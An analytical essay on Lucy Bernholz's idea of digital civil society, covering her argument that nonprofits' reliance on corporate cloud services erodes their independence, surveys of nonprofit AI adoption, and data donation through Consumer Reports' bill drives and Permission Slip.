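# Lucy Bernholz's concept of digital civil society and what it implies for governing technology

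## What Bernholz means by digital civil society

Digital civil society, a term from the study of philanthropy, covers all the ways people voluntarily use private resources for public benefit in the digital age, from a charity's donor database to a protest that strangers organise through a hashtag. Lucy Bernholz, a historian by training who studies philanthropy at Stanford University, has developed the idea since 2013 in papers with colleagues and in the Blueprint, her annual forecast on philanthropy. She was the founding director of Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab from 2014 to 2024.

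Bernholz's concept began as an argument about the boundaries between charities, companies and the state, and computers played a small part in it. By 2025 it had become a claim that no civil society exists apart from digital systems.

### Civil society as a third space

Civil society means the voluntary groups, formal or informal, through which people act together outside government and business. Bernholz (2017), in *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, the Blueprint for 2018, calls it a "third space" and compares it to an immune system for democracy. Her defense of it starts with the minorities who lose nearly every vote under majority rule. A democracy must at least keep them from revolting, and civil society gives them an outlet. More hopefully, it lets people without power or numbers build both and eventually persuade the majority. It also lets people pursue worthwhile causes that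 will never be a majority's priority.

None of it works if the government decides which groups may exist. Independence from business matters for a related reason. Much of what people do together earns nothing, and a group that answers to investors will eventually have to justify it. *Bowling Online* (Niparko, 2026) quotes the political scientist Larry Diamond's 1994 definition, which requires autonomy from the state but does not mention the market. Bernholz requires independence from both, and independence from the market becomes important once companies own the servers.

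Bernholz writes that calling civil society truly independent is "aspirational at best", since governments decide how groups may raise money, what they must report and how they must run themselves. She also lists older pressures unrelated to computers, such as research funded by interested parties and the influence of a few very large donors. Her claim must therefore be that digital systems add a new kind of dependence to several old ones. This is more believable than claiming that civil society was independent before digital systems, but it also makes the effect of those systems hard to isolate.

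### The argument for fences

The first of the Stanford papers, *Good Fences* (2013), is about those older pressures. Bernholz wrote it with two political theorists, Chiara Cordelli and Rob Reich. The three ask whether it matters who produces a public benefit, so long as somebody does. They call the view that it doesn't "sector agnosticism", and they take it seriously. More car-sharing means lower emissions whether a company or a nonprofit runs the cars, and companies find it easier to raise the money to grow. On that view, policy should reward the result regardless of the organization's legal form.

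Their reply begins with microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Banks can expand it well beyond what any philanthropist could pay for. But because banks seek a return, less of their money reaches the ventures that serve the very poorest, and those ventures may still need grants.

A second danger is regulatory. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court opened the way for certain nonprofits to spend heavily on elections. American election law is meant to make donors' names public, while nonprofit law has long let donors stay anonymous, which protects people who fund unpopular causes. A nonprofit that also spends on elections now falls under both sets of rules. Forcing it to disclose its donors would expose people who fund unpopular causes, but letting it keep them anonymous gives rich donors a hidden way to influence politics. Some reformers would sort nonprofits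 into clearer tax classes. Bernholz and colleagues doubt that this would help, because they think the court confused two spheres of social life, not just two parts of the tax code.

The last danger concerns things that are hard to count, like trust and civic engagement. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors can crowd out their sense of duty, and the paper extends this worry from individual donors to whole organisations. This is probably the paper's weakest step, because it gives no evidence that an organisation's motives respond to money in the way a person's might. The conclusion is suitably conditional. The sector that supplies a good may not matter if people want only a simple quantity of it, but it may matter if they also want social bonds.

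The second paper, *The Emergence of Digital Civil Society*, has the same three authors and came out of a workshop at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS). People sometimes date it to 2013, but the Stanford PACS *Publications* page lists it under August 2015, which is the safer date. Its title uses the new name, and its opening question lists digital technologies alongside market forces and public policy as a cause of change. The examples in its introduction are still about money and law, such as government supplying about thirty percent of nonprofit funding and nonprofits being under pressure to behave like efficient firms. The introduction mostly describes boundaries shifting, whereas *Good Fences* argued for keeping them.

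### From legal forms to principles

By then Bernholz had already extended the idea beyond nonprofits in the Blueprint. Candid's *Digital Civil Society*, an extract from the 2015 edition, describes people who did public work through loose networks: those who discussed sexual violence on Twitter under the hashtag #yesallwomen, participants who covered the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police killing, and volunteers who used open mapping platforms after natural disasters. They gave their time to a cause rather than an organisation, so a count of registered nonprofits would miss them.

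If legal form no longer marks out civil society, a set of principles might. In an undated post for the philanthropy magazine *Alliance*, Bernholz introduced her essay on six principles that the digital age is remaking: free expression, peaceful assembly, privacy, consent, ownership and public accountability. The first three are familiar civil liberties, while the others have more to do with who may use a resource, on what terms, and who answers for it. The list does not include tax status or corporate form, which took up much of *Good Fences*.

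Some of these principles follow roughly from the wording of the definition. Candid's *Guiding Principles and Values for Digital Civil Society* goes through it almost word by word. From "voluntary" it derives consent practices, from "private" rules on ownership, security and recourse, and from "public" open work that others can reuse. The last inference is shaky because a benefit can reach many people without the underlying data being open to them. A refuge for people fleeing violence, for example, benefits the public partly by keeping its records closed.

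The word "voluntarily" was added to Bernholz's definition later. The 2013 version, as Niparko quotes it, describes using private resources to organise, create, distribute and fund public benefits. The extract from the 2015 Blueprint is shorter and also omits "voluntarily", but the word appears by the 2018 edition. This small change matters if consent is supposed to follow from the definition, because it would depend on that word.

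### The 2018 framework

In the Blueprint for 2018, Bernholz replaced "social economy", the term used in earlier editions, with "digital civil society" in the title. "Social economy" had meant the whole range of enterprises and funders that put private resources to public use. She explained that the older phrase describes institutions and flows of money, while "civil society" describes their purpose. The new term still covers nonprofits, cooperatives, informal associations, social businesses, impact investors, political donors and individual activists. It also covers the companies and other influences that come with digital dependence, which means relying on software, storage and networks whose rules a company or a government sets.

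This definition is in tension with *Good Fences*. An impact investor is a market actor and a political donor works in electoral politics, and the 2013 paper raised concerns about exactly these crossings. One could reconcile the two by treating the definition as a map of where public-benefit work happens and the fences as advice on how to regulate it. Bernholz does something like this in the same edition when she asks which structures suit which purposes, though she says there is not yet useful evidence on the answer.

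The framework adds a reason for using the word "digital". Companies and governments own or monitor most of digital space, so a group that meets there depends on the two sectors it is supposed to be independent of. The edition also drew on a year of conversations in eight countries with nonprofit leaders, regulators, engineers and others. Bernholz acknowledges that this was not a scientific sample. The conversations are good evidence of what informed people were worrying about, but much weaker evidence of how common the problem was.

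A year later, in *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, the Blueprint for 2019, Bernholz (2018) described the series as widening in scope over time. She had first wanted readers to look beyond the grants that foundations make to nonprofits, and then urged them to "assume digital". Civil society today, she wrote, is "not just yesterday's institutions plus digital tools".

### The Lab, the seminar and the 2025 claim

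Bernholz (2024), in *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, the Blueprint for 2025, dates the launch of the Digital Civil Society Lab to 2014, shortly after Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how widely the US government was watching its own citizens and others. The Lab's name already appears on *Good Fences*, from September 2013. That paper mentions privacy only in passing and does not mention government surveillance. In the later Blueprints, surveillance is half of the problem, and the Snowden disclosures are a likely reason for the shift.

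Accounts of the closure differ too. Bernholz writes that the Lab closed in 2024, after ten years. Stanford PACS's *Updates from the Digital Civil Society Lab* (September 2024) announced a gradual wind-down ending in June 2025. It cited the departure of several leaders and a "strategic reinvention" at the parent centre. By its own count, the Lab had supported 12 postdoctoral scholars and more than 40 community fellows.

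The 2025 edition has a chapter called "All civil society is digital civil society", which looks back on the Lab's teaching. In the Stanford seminar, Bernholz and her colleagues sorted civic action by its relation to technology:

- action *using* digital tools, as when organisers coordinate a protest by mobile phone;
- action *on* digital systems, as when people gather around a hashtag;
- action *about* digital systems, as in the fight for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

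A single campaign can fit all of these categories at once. Someone who posts a pro-net-neutrality hashtag from a phone is using a tool, acting on a platform and arguing about the network. The categories therefore describe aspects of what people do, and would be a poor way to classify organisations.

The seminar also described digital civil society as the ways people "come together to make change", with no mention of resources. The older definition still appears at the front of the same volume, so this is a shift of emphasis, but it moves the concept from giving towards assembly. Bernholz also returns to the boundary around civil society. She now says that the challenge is to keep civil society distinct from business and government in how it handles data, as tax and corporate law once did for how it handled money.

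### Two narrower definitions

Other writers use the term more narrowly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitale Zivilgesellschaft fördern*, a 2019 German discussion paper from a joint project of several foundations and research groups, is about how government could support civil society through digital change. It distinguishes three groups. "Digital specialists" exist because of new technology and its social effects. "Pioneers" are older organisations, such as the German Red Cross, that have begun to take on digital questions as a subject. "Novices" use technology mainly to improve their communications or office work, and the paper reports that a large part of German civil society was still in this group. The distinction is useful because the groups have different needs. Specialists do valuable work but constantly worry about money, while novices need help with strategy and skills.

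Niparko defines digital civil society by activity, as civic mobilisation that takes place online, or that starts there and carries on offline. Researchers can try to count such activity. In February 2024 he surveyed 348 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that recruits research participants. Of these, 47.1% belonged to an online group and 42.8% had engaged with an online petition in the past year, though only 2.3% had created one. About 12% had gone to an offline event they had heard about online. When he asked what the term "digital civil society" brought to mind, 59.2% picked "slacktivism", meaning support that takes almost no effort.

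The sample matched the US population on census characteristics, but everyone in it was already online enough to take surveys for a research platform, so the percentages probably overstate participation. Membership is also a loose measure of participation. Niparko compares the silent member of an online group to someone on the books of a parish choir who never comes to rehearsal. Although his definition depends on separating online from offline civil society, he wonders whether researchers should separate them at all, given that people in Iran have faced death sentences after posting dissent on blogs and social media.

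### Does the term pick anything out?

An obvious objection to Bernholz's broad version is that it doesn't distinguish digital civil society from civil society. Candid's *It Really Is About the Infrastructure* defines civil society as "the voluntary use of private resources for public benefit". Digital civil society is the same thing "in the digital age". Everyone now alive is acting in the digital age, so the extra words exclude nobody, and the 2025 chapter title is more or less an admission of this.

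Bernholz said in an interview with Andrea Nienhaus that digital civil society includes a new resource, data, alongside the time and money that people have always given. Data is not entirely new to civil society, since churches and unions kept membership lists long before computers. But digital technology has changed how easily others can copy such records and who else holds them.

The term is better understood as describing a condition than a category, much as "industrial economy" describes how a whole economy runs, including its farms. Bernholz's writing mostly fits this reading. To be more than a slogan, however, the term has to describe a condition that makes a difference and can affect some groups more than others. Her examples suggest that its effect does vary. Some organisations that work on contested issues limit the data they collect and delete what they no longer need. Others use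 the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers whose operators set their own rules. These groups are as digital as any other but depend considerably less on a large company.

But then the useful variable is digital dependence, and "digital civil society" mainly names where to look for it. The word "all" is also too strong. The 2018 edition accounts for places without broadband by saying that people there aspire to connect. That is surely true of many of them, but wanting a connection doesn't mean that a village association's records are stored on a company's server.

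Reading digital civil society as a condition gives no way to tell whether it is growing, or which groups a funder should support first. Niparko's definition is better for measuring growth, and the German scheme is better for choosing whom to fund. Both deal poorly with a kind of organisation that Bernholz treats as typical, such as a food bank that never campaigns or raises money online but keeps its client list with a software company. Niparko's definition excludes the food bank, and the German scheme classes it as a novice, meaning a group that has yet to take up digital questions.

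## A nonprofit's records on a company's servers

In Bernholz's view, a food bank that keeps its client list with a software company has given up some of its independence. She put this most strongly in a September 2020 essay for the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, a trade publication. According to the essay's headline, digital dependence has "obliterated" the notion of nonprofit independence, and in the text she calls the idea of an independent space for civic action "a farce". *Reimagining Philanthropy* (Bernholz, 2020) reprints the essay with four companion pieces.

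### The argument in premises

Taken together with the 2018 framework and the Blueprint for 2025, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Civil society serves democracy by being independent of government and business.
2. Nonprofits, protesters and informal groups now depend on digital systems for nearly everything they do.
3. Companies own almost all of those systems, and governments monitor them.
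4. The owner of such a system, not the group using it, decides how to keep, use and disclose the group's records.
5. A group that lacks this control over its records is not independent.

Because companies control nonprofits' records, Bernholz argues, civil society has lost the independence that made it useful. Her 2020 essay pictures the work of the country's nonprofits as a few folders on the hard drives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and concludes: "There is nothing independent in this scenario." She describes the companies' control most clearly in the 2025 Blueprint, where she tells nonprofit staff that their organisation is "but a folder in their filing cabinet", meaning the cloud company's. Her conclusion there is softer, however. She writes that digital dependence "diminish[es]" civil society's ability to counterbalance companies and resist government overreach.

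Few people would dispute the first three premises, at least for the United States, and anyone can check the fourth against a vendor's contract. The argument depends mainly on the fifth, which is more open to question because many organisations rely on things they don't control and people still call them independent.

### Following the records

A hypothetical legal-aid group with six staff helps tenants and immigrants. It keeps its client notes, donor list and email in Google Workspace, Google's package of office software. The *Google Workspace Terms of Service* (Google, 2022), published that April, is the general agreement. The *Service Specific Terms* (Google, 2026), dated October 12, covers particular features.

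The notes are stored on Google's servers, and with some editions the group can choose to keep them in the United States or Europe. The group keeps the intellectual property in its data. Google promises to use that data only to provide the service and support or as the group instructs, and never for advertising. The filing-cabinet image is therefore misleading about who owns the records, though it is right about where they are. Google does reserve the right to look at customer data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable-use policy.

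Google also writes the terms and can change them. Changes to the general agreement take effect when the customer's next term begins, which is at most a month away on the monthly plan, and continuing to use the service counts as accepting them. The October terms replaced versions from February and July of the same year, and a six-person office has probably not read all three.

Police who want the notes on one client can go to Google instead of the group. Under the 2022 agreement, Google may disclose a customer's confidential information, which presumably includes client notes, to the extent that legal process requires. Google must make commercially reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, and must comply with the customer's reasonable requests about opposing the disclosure. Neither duty applies if Google determines that fulfilling it could violate the legal process, obstruct a government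 investigation, or lead to death or serious injury.

Bernholz writes that vendors will share data with law enforcement under their own policies, not the nonprofit's. This is mostly right, though it understates the role of the law, since a court could also order the nonprofit itself to hand over the notes. The nonprofit would then know about the order, and its lawyers could argue that the notes were privileged. If the order goes to Google instead, the nonprofit may not find out in time to object, or at all. Bernholz gives no figures for how often this happens to nonprofits.

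The group can protect itself to some extent with Google's client-side encryption, in which an outside service chosen by the customer manages the keys. Google warns that it cannot recover the data if a key is lost, which implies that it couldn't read the data for the police either. But the group then risks losing its records, and it has to depend on one more supplier.

Losing the account is a more ordinary risk. If Google finds a breach of its acceptable-use policy and asks the group to correct it, the group has 24 hours to do so before Google may suspend the service. Google can suspend an account immediately if it suspects a break-in or reasonably believes the law requires suspension. It promises to lift such a suspension once the cause is resolved, but that could be too late for a lawyer with a hearing the next morning. The group generally loses access to its data when the agreement ends.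 On one edition, Essentials Starter, Google may close the account for its own convenience with 90 days' notice.

A small group could also lose control of its accounts by accident. If it signed up with an email address and never verified its domain name, whoever later verifies the domain, possibly a former volunteer who once registered the group's web address, takes over the accounts and everything in them. Google also caps damages, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer paid in the preceding 12 months, which could be close to nothing for a group with a donated account.

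The last question is whether Google trains AI on the notes. Bernholz wrote in the 2025 Blueprint that vendors had "likely already" used nonprofits' documents, spreadsheets and databases to train AI without the nonprofits' knowledge. She cites no source for this. Under the October 2026 terms, Google will not use customer data to train or fine-tune the generative models behind Workspace's AI features without the customer's permission or instruction.

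This promise is weaker for beta and preview features. Google may use whatever customers put through such a feature to develop and improve it, and any Google products used with it, subject to its confidentiality and data-protection terms. It is unclear whether "improve" can include training. Google bars government customers from putting live data into previews. It also bars all customers from putting in health information that US law protects, but it has no such rule for a legal-aid client's immigration history.

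None of this refutes Bernholz, because a contract from October 2026 isn't proof of what vendors did before January 2025, and a company may not do what it promises. But calling something "likely" requires some evidence, and for private files held under terms like these, her claim is only a suspicion. It is more plausible for material a nonprofit has published. Her list includes social media use, and elsewhere in the chapter she worries about AI companies scraping the web.

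### What the cloud adds to older kinds of dependence

Apart from the training claim, the contract largely supports the premise about control. It is harder to say whether a group without that control has lost its independence, because nonprofits have always relied on others. A legal-aid office in 1980 had a bank that could see its donors' cheques, a landlord who could evict it and a telephone company that carried its calls. It may well have had a government contract too, as the nonprofit sector gets about a third of its money from government.

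A week before the essay on digital dependence, in the same series, Bernholz drew on the sociologist Elisabeth Clemens's *Civic Gifts* to call nonprofit independence a "powerful myth", because public policy and public money had shaped nonprofits all along. If that independence was a myth, digital systems cannot have obliterated it. At most they have added to older kinds of dependence, which leaves the question of what a group loses by moving its files to the cloud.

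A nonprofit that keeps its records on a company's servers mostly keeps its freedom to decide what to do. A government funder can set conditions on which clients a legal-aid group accepts, while Google has no obvious interest in the matter so long as the group follows Google's policies. Bernholz's clearest example of a company influencing a nonprofit's positions involves corporate donations, which have always carried that risk, rather than servers. She writes that nonprofits become reluctant to push for city-run broadband when cable companies give to their annual funds.

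A nonprofit that keeps its records on a company's servers loses some of its ability to keep secrets. The bank had records of payments and the telephone company had records of calls, but neither had notes of what a client had said. A cloud provider holds all of this in one place. When the notes were on paper, police generally had to come to the office to get them, so the nonprofit knew. A landlord might have had a few nonprofit tenants, but a handful of companies now hold the records of a large part of the sector, and a change in one company's terms can affect all of its customers.

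In a 2020 talk, Bernholz described the companies that store people's discussions as landlords whose tenants have few rights, according to notes in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Bernholz*. In another talk, she said the issue was control and agency as well as privacy.

A more defensible fifth premise would be that a group is less able to oppose the state if it cannot keep its records from the state or count on access to them. This matters much more for an office that defends people against deportation than for a choir. The premise also supports the milder wording of 2025 better than the "farce" of 2020. But it describes a vulnerability, and to show actual harm one would want cases in which groups turned clients away, dropped campaigns or lost in court because of where their records were stored. Bernholz argues from how the arrangement works rather than from such cases.

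### Cost, security and reach

For a six-person office, the realistic alternative to Google may be an old computer under somebody's desk, which someone would have to update, back up and secure. For most groups, theft is probably a more likely threat than a court order. In a survey cited in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers' Backs*, almost nine in ten nonprofit leaders said that tight budgets hampered their adoption of technology. *Philanthropic Reset*, a white paper that Google distributes, makes the stronger argument that nonprofits without modern technology struggle to serve the communities that most need them. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could still be true.

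Some of the benefits are close to those in the illustration. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, describes Mobile Pathways, an immigration nonprofit with a budget of about $1 million. Legal-aid workers enter a client's government-issued identification number, and the nonprofit's software assembles a case history from public records. More than 80% of users said it improved their understanding of cases. A less impressive example is Community Rebuilders, a housing nonprofit in Michigan that gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 60 staff and reports saving more than 15 hours a week in campaign season. If that is the total for all staff, each person saves around 15 minutes a week.

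Bernholz's reply leaves room for nonprofits to use computers. In the 2020 essay she describes free and cheap software as a form of seduction that draws nonprofits into dependence before they have thought about the consequences. The 2025 Blueprint asks them to weigh convenience against possible harm, and reminds them that they are "responsible for sensitive data on other people". This is her best point, because the nonprofit gets the savings while much of the risk falls on clients who had no say in choosing the software. Her reply is strong when the software holds case notes, but much weaker when it only sends a newsletter.

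She is also doubtful about particular AI tools. A chatbot that suggests charities to donors can only recommend those in its database, and if gifts lead to further recommendations, money will tend to flow to groups that are already well resourced. She ran the earlier Blueprints through Google's NotebookLM, but learned very little from it and cut the results.

### How nonprofits use AI

Estimates of how many nonprofits use AI vary a lot. DiGiovanni and Levesque (2025) surveyed 1,321 nonprofit professionals in 2024 for *The State of AI in Nonprofits 2025*. According to the summary of their results in NonProfit PRO's *2025 AI Benchmark Report* (2025), 66% of nonprofits with budgets above $1 million were adopting AI tools, against 34% of smaller ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Findings From Our Nonprofit Technology Survey* puts current use at 46%. The highest figure, 92% of 346 nonprofits,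 comes from *The 2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report* (2026) by Virtuous, which sells software to nonprofits but also reports that only 7% said AI had expanded what their team could accomplish.

AI use has grown quickly among nonprofits built around technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding* reports that 13 of the 247 applicants to Fast Forward, an accelerator for such groups, called themselves AI-powered in 2024. A year later, nearly half of applicants did.

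The most detailed numbers come from a 2026 survey by Bridgespan and NTEN, a membership network for nonprofit technology staff. It drew 917 respondents, but they could skip questions, so the number of answers varies. Wong and colleagues report the following:

| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their organisation is missing meaningful opportunities to use AI | 70% | 722 |
| AI is meaningfully integrated into their work | 4% | 722 |
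| Their organisation has a formal one- to two-year AI roadmap | 8% | 340 |
| Their organisation has written guidance on safe and responsible use | 38% | 403 |
| AI had a positive effect on staff time, US nonprofits | 59% | 291 |
| AI had a positive effect on staff time, nonprofits elsewhere | 72% | 60 |
| AI extended the reach or scale of services, US nonprofits | 28% | 292 |
| AI extended the reach or scale of services, nonprofits elsewhere | 42% | 60 |

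More than half of respondents used AI to summarise documents, do research or help with administration. The low figure for integration therefore means that individuals use AI without the organisation having changed much around them, not that nonprofits avoid it. The survey for NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026) was open to anyone working in a nonprofit or foundation, and the invitation asked people to forward it through their networks, so the sample presumably overrepresents people interested in AI. Bridgespan's *Turning AI Opportunity into Strategy* (2026) leads with the missed opportunities, though it accepts that some organisations may be right not to adopt AI.

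The figure on written guidance matters most to Bernholz's argument. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* similarly reports that nearly half of the nonprofits in the Virtuous survey had no formal AI policy. Google's promise about training covers what the legal-aid group's staff do in the group's own Workspace account. If one of them pastes a client's notes into another company's chatbot, that company's terms apply. A one-page rule against this might protect clients more than changing vendors would.

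### Free tools from AI companies

Wong and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had no AI-related funding, which helps explain why gifts from AI companies are attractive. Keosha Varela, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes two large ones. Anthropic's Claude Corps is a $150 million programme that gives nonprofits trained fellows, grants and AI tools. OpenAI's foundation arm has committed another $50 million to a fund for nonprofits and public service organisations that use AI.

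Varela thinks the sector is getting an "incredible offer", but she wants nonprofits to secure at least an equal part in deciding how an AI company's tools read and store their data, and whether the company may train on it, before they accept. They should also plan how they would switch to another provider and what they would do once the free tools and staff are gone. Many nonprofits have already been stuck with a donor database that was too expensive to replace.

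So far this is close to Bernholz's warning about free software. But Varela also asks whether nonprofits get too little in return, since the companies may learn a lot from working with them. She suggests, among other things, that AI companies give nonprofits stock along with the tools. This might make the nonprofits more financially secure, but on Bernholz's terms it would make the problem worse, because a nonprofit that owns shares in its vendor gains when the vendor does. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that nonprofits and foundations have already raised concerns about the independence of the OpenAI Foundation, now the largest nonprofit in the United States, which remains closely linked to the company.

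### Signal and the fediverse

Bernholz proposed three remedies in 2020: alternative technologies, new kinds of organisation for holding data, and better public policy. Her main examples of alternative technology are now Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the fediverse.

A nonprofit makes Signal. In the 2025 Blueprint, Bernholz argues that the nonprofit form matters because it brings accountability and restricts how the organisation can be funded. In the legal-aid case, however, encryption is the main protection. An operator that can't read a message can't give its text to the police, whether it is a charity or a company. The nonprofit form matters more for what happens later, such as whether the owners could sell the service or start to run it for advertisers. Bernholz doesn't say who pays for Signal or whose servers it uses, both of which affect its independence. Signal also runs on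 phones, nearly all of which use an operating system from Apple or Google.

The fediverse spreads control more widely because anyone with the skill and money can set up a social media server and connect it to the others. Bernholz contrasts this with Meta and X, where one company makes the rules, and algorithms sort what people see. But somebody has to pay for each server, and an operator who rents one from a cloud company still depends on that company. A legal-aid group that joins someone else's server also depends on its operator, who may be a volunteer without a lawyer to consult if the police request the group's records. The group may have more influence over that person than over Meta, and it can move to another server or start its own.

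The group could use Signal for urgent conversations with clients and a fediverse account for public announcements, but neither replaces Workspace as a place to keep its case notes and donor list. The group would have to run its own server for those records, find a host it trusts more than Google, or encrypt the notes and leave them in Workspace.

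## Consumers who donate their data

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, has asked the public to give it records as a gift. This is less common than collecting data in order to help people, as a legal-aid group does when it keeps notes on its clients. Data donation means giving data, instead of money or time, to an organisation for a public purpose. Bernholz uses Consumer Reports as an example, although only part of what it did fits that definition.

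### From cable bills to an app

In the Blueprint for 2025, Bernholz briefly describes how Consumer Reports asked people to donate pictures of their cable bills and got an inbox full of shaky phone photos. Consumer Reports then helped volunteers try to use their rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which she misnames the "California Community Protection Act". Using these rights was so laborious that Consumer Reports built an app, Permission Slip, to make it easier.

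Bernholz gives no dates or numbers for the bill drive she describes. Consumer Reports has run two, and the first fits her order of events. In 2018, "hundreds of members" sent in their cable television bills (Consumer Reports, 2019). Consumer Reports analysed nearly 800 bills and found that company-imposed fees added an average of $37 a month, or 24%, to the advertised price.

The second drive, for broadband bills, began in July 2021, when Consumer Reports (2021) appealed to "thousands of consumers". One of its partners, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, said the target was 30,000 households. Consumer Reports received more than 22,000 bills, from every state. It published the number of bills but not the number of donors, though the two are presumably close.

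Consumer Reports' *Fight for Fair Internet* reports that researchers found a price for internet service on 18,359 of the 22,088 bills they analysed, with a median of $74.99 a month. On 2,827 bills, the provider had bundled internet with television or telephone service without itemising it, so neither the customer nor the researchers could tell what the internet service cost. Many donors also ran speed tests, and those on the fastest plans, advertised at 940 to 1,200 megabits per second, got median speeds of 360 to 373. Customers paid about $5 a month less in areas where the bills came from at least three providers.

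The donors chose to take part, so the median describes them and not the country, as Consumer Reports acknowledges. The $5 gap is also hard to interpret, because places with several providers probably differ in other ways, such as population density. But some findings don't need a representative sample, such as the finding that Comcast left the internet price off 1,810 of these bills.

Since January 2020, California law has let people see the data a company holds on them, delete it and stop its sale. In a Consumer Reports study (2020) that May and June, 543 California volunteers told 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, not to sell their data. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link the law requires, and on 12.6% none of them could. At least 14% of the time, a burdensome or broken process stopped people from using their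 rights.

The law also lets people appoint an "authorized agent" to make requests for them. Consumer Reports tried this role for 124 volunteers, and in the fall of 2021 it sent another 204 requests for 104 people, according to its *On Authorized Agents*. Permission Slip, the service that grew out of these trials, began in 2022, ran for a time as a private test, and opened to the public in October 2023. A week later, users had started a million requests, by Consumer Reports' count.

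The app now belongs to DeleteMe, a company that removes people's personal information from the internet. Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip’s Next Chapter with DeleteMe* announced the transfer in May 2026 and said DeleteMe should be running the app fully by July. The app is still available from Apple and Google. Consumer Reports put the total number of requests at nearly 5 million, although a month earlier Consumer Reports (2026) had told California's privacy regulator "more than 2 million". The two figures may count different things.

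Of these, only the bills were clearly donations. Someone who uses Permission Slip tells a company to delete data or stop selling it, which is closer to taking data back. The transfer is also awkward for Bernholz, who wants civil society to offer an alternative to companies. Consumer Reports expected users to find the change "seamless", which is convenient, but people who chose a nonprofit to act for them may not notice that a company now does.

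### Data beside time and money

Bernholz made her fullest case for counting data as a gift in her 2021 book *How We Give Now*. According to *Money, time, and data*, a review by Pearson (2022), the book grew out of conversations she held around the United States in 2019. She asked people how they gave to make the world a better place, and they talked about shopping choices, advocacy and help for neighbours as well as donations. The book counts all of these as giving, along with sharing personal data. The publisher's summary (Penguin Random House, *How We Give Now*) mentions people who give genetic data for medical research through a nonprofit.

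In August 2022 Bernholz took part in an online event on "dataraising", the data equivalent of fundraising. The announcement, Stanford PACS's *Dataraising and Digital Civil Society* (2022), includes the example of iNaturalist, where people contribute photographs of nature that also inform climate scientists.

Such a wide definition of giving needs a limit. Pearson retells the book's opening, in which Bernholz visits her doctor and a digital assistant asks for her health information. A patient who answers to get treatment is hardly making a gift, but a householder who photographs a bill for Consumer Reports is making one, because nothing she needs depends on it.

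The book's broader point, that official statistics miss much of what people give, seems to have had more influence than the part about data. Robinson (2026), in *We don't need more Rosey robots*, cites the book for the broader point, then lists mutual aid, remittances, crowdfunding and religious giving, but not data.

Data is treated as a separate resource from money and time because a donor can give it away and still have it. Bernholz told Nienhaus that foundations exist only because of how money works: "I have it and you don't." A foundation that gives money away no longer has it. Time is similar, since a volunteer can't spend the same afternoon at two charities.

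If a donor splits $100 equally between two charities, each gets $50, and a theft from one doesn't affect the other's $50. If 1,000 people instead share their broadband bills with both charities, each charity gets all 1,000 bills, and the donors keep the originals. But a leak at either charity exposes every donor, along with anyone else named on a bill. If each charity has a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, and the risks are independent, sharing with the second charity raises the donors' risk from 5% to 9.75%.

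Donated data also gains more from pooling than donated money does. A $50 gift is useful on its own, but researchers can learn almost nothing about the market from one broadband bill. Consumer Reports could compare areas and providers only because thousands of people sent in their bills.

Because data is easy to copy, people can also protect it by making backups, which they can't do with money. Bernholz writes that people she calls "archivists" copied environmental data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to Canadian servers in 2016, in a rush to create backups outside the US government's reach. But the data already belonged to the public, so the archivists mostly donated time and storage. Someone also has to pay for the servers and show that the copy is accurate, and a copy from 2016 contains no later measurements.

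In the same passage, Bernholz urges American nonprofits whose missions conflict with the new administration's to move their own records offshore without putting people in harm's way. That condition is hard to meet because, although copying air-pollution readings endangers nobody, a second copy of a legal-aid group's client notes could also be stolen or subpoenaed.

### Rules for donated data

Data governance means the rules and procedures an organisation uses to decide what data to collect, keep, share and delete. Bernholz advised organisations to get permission from the people the data describes, collect only what they can protect, and make data public when possible (Malhotra, 2016). Her later advice also covers deleting data and using it in ways tied to the nonprofit's mission.

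For the broadband drive, consent would mean telling donors who will see their bills and why. Limiting collection would mean taking the price, fees, speed and postal code but not the account number. Once researchers had copied those details into a table and checked them, they could delete the photographs of the bills. Tying use to mission would let Consumer Reports use the table in its campaign for cheaper broadband, as it said it would, but not sell the table to a marketing firm.

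Making data public by default is hard to reconcile with the other rules. The table might be safe to publish with the names removed, but the photographs would not be. If a small town has only one customer on an unusual plan, even the table might identify that person. Publishing by default suits the environmental archive better than it suits data from people's bills.

Bernholz also applies the rules to funders. She told Nienhaus that foundations should stop demanding data from the nonprofits they support, because doing so endangers the people those nonprofits serve. She suggests that foundations replace the word "data" with "a person" when deciding what to ask for, so that a request for data on 500 clients becomes a request for 500 people.

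Bernholz developed Digital Impact, a free, curated collection of data-governance tools for organisations, with the support of many foundations and nonprofits. Her Blueprints have also included worksheets, workshop agendas and document templates. These tools can help a nonprofit's staff write a consent form or decide when to delete a file, but they leave the decisions with the staff, which Bernholz increasingly sees as part of the problem.

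### Who decides

In a June 2024 essay for *Alliance*, which the 2025 Blueprint reprints, Bernholz argues that whether a good is shared "is determined by how it is governed, not what it is". The same pasture can be a commons or a private field. She treats Wikipedia and the Internet Archive as imperfect digital commons, and says that users' role in controlling a resource is critical. A nonprofit's legal form may help keep a resource shared but doesn't guarantee it.

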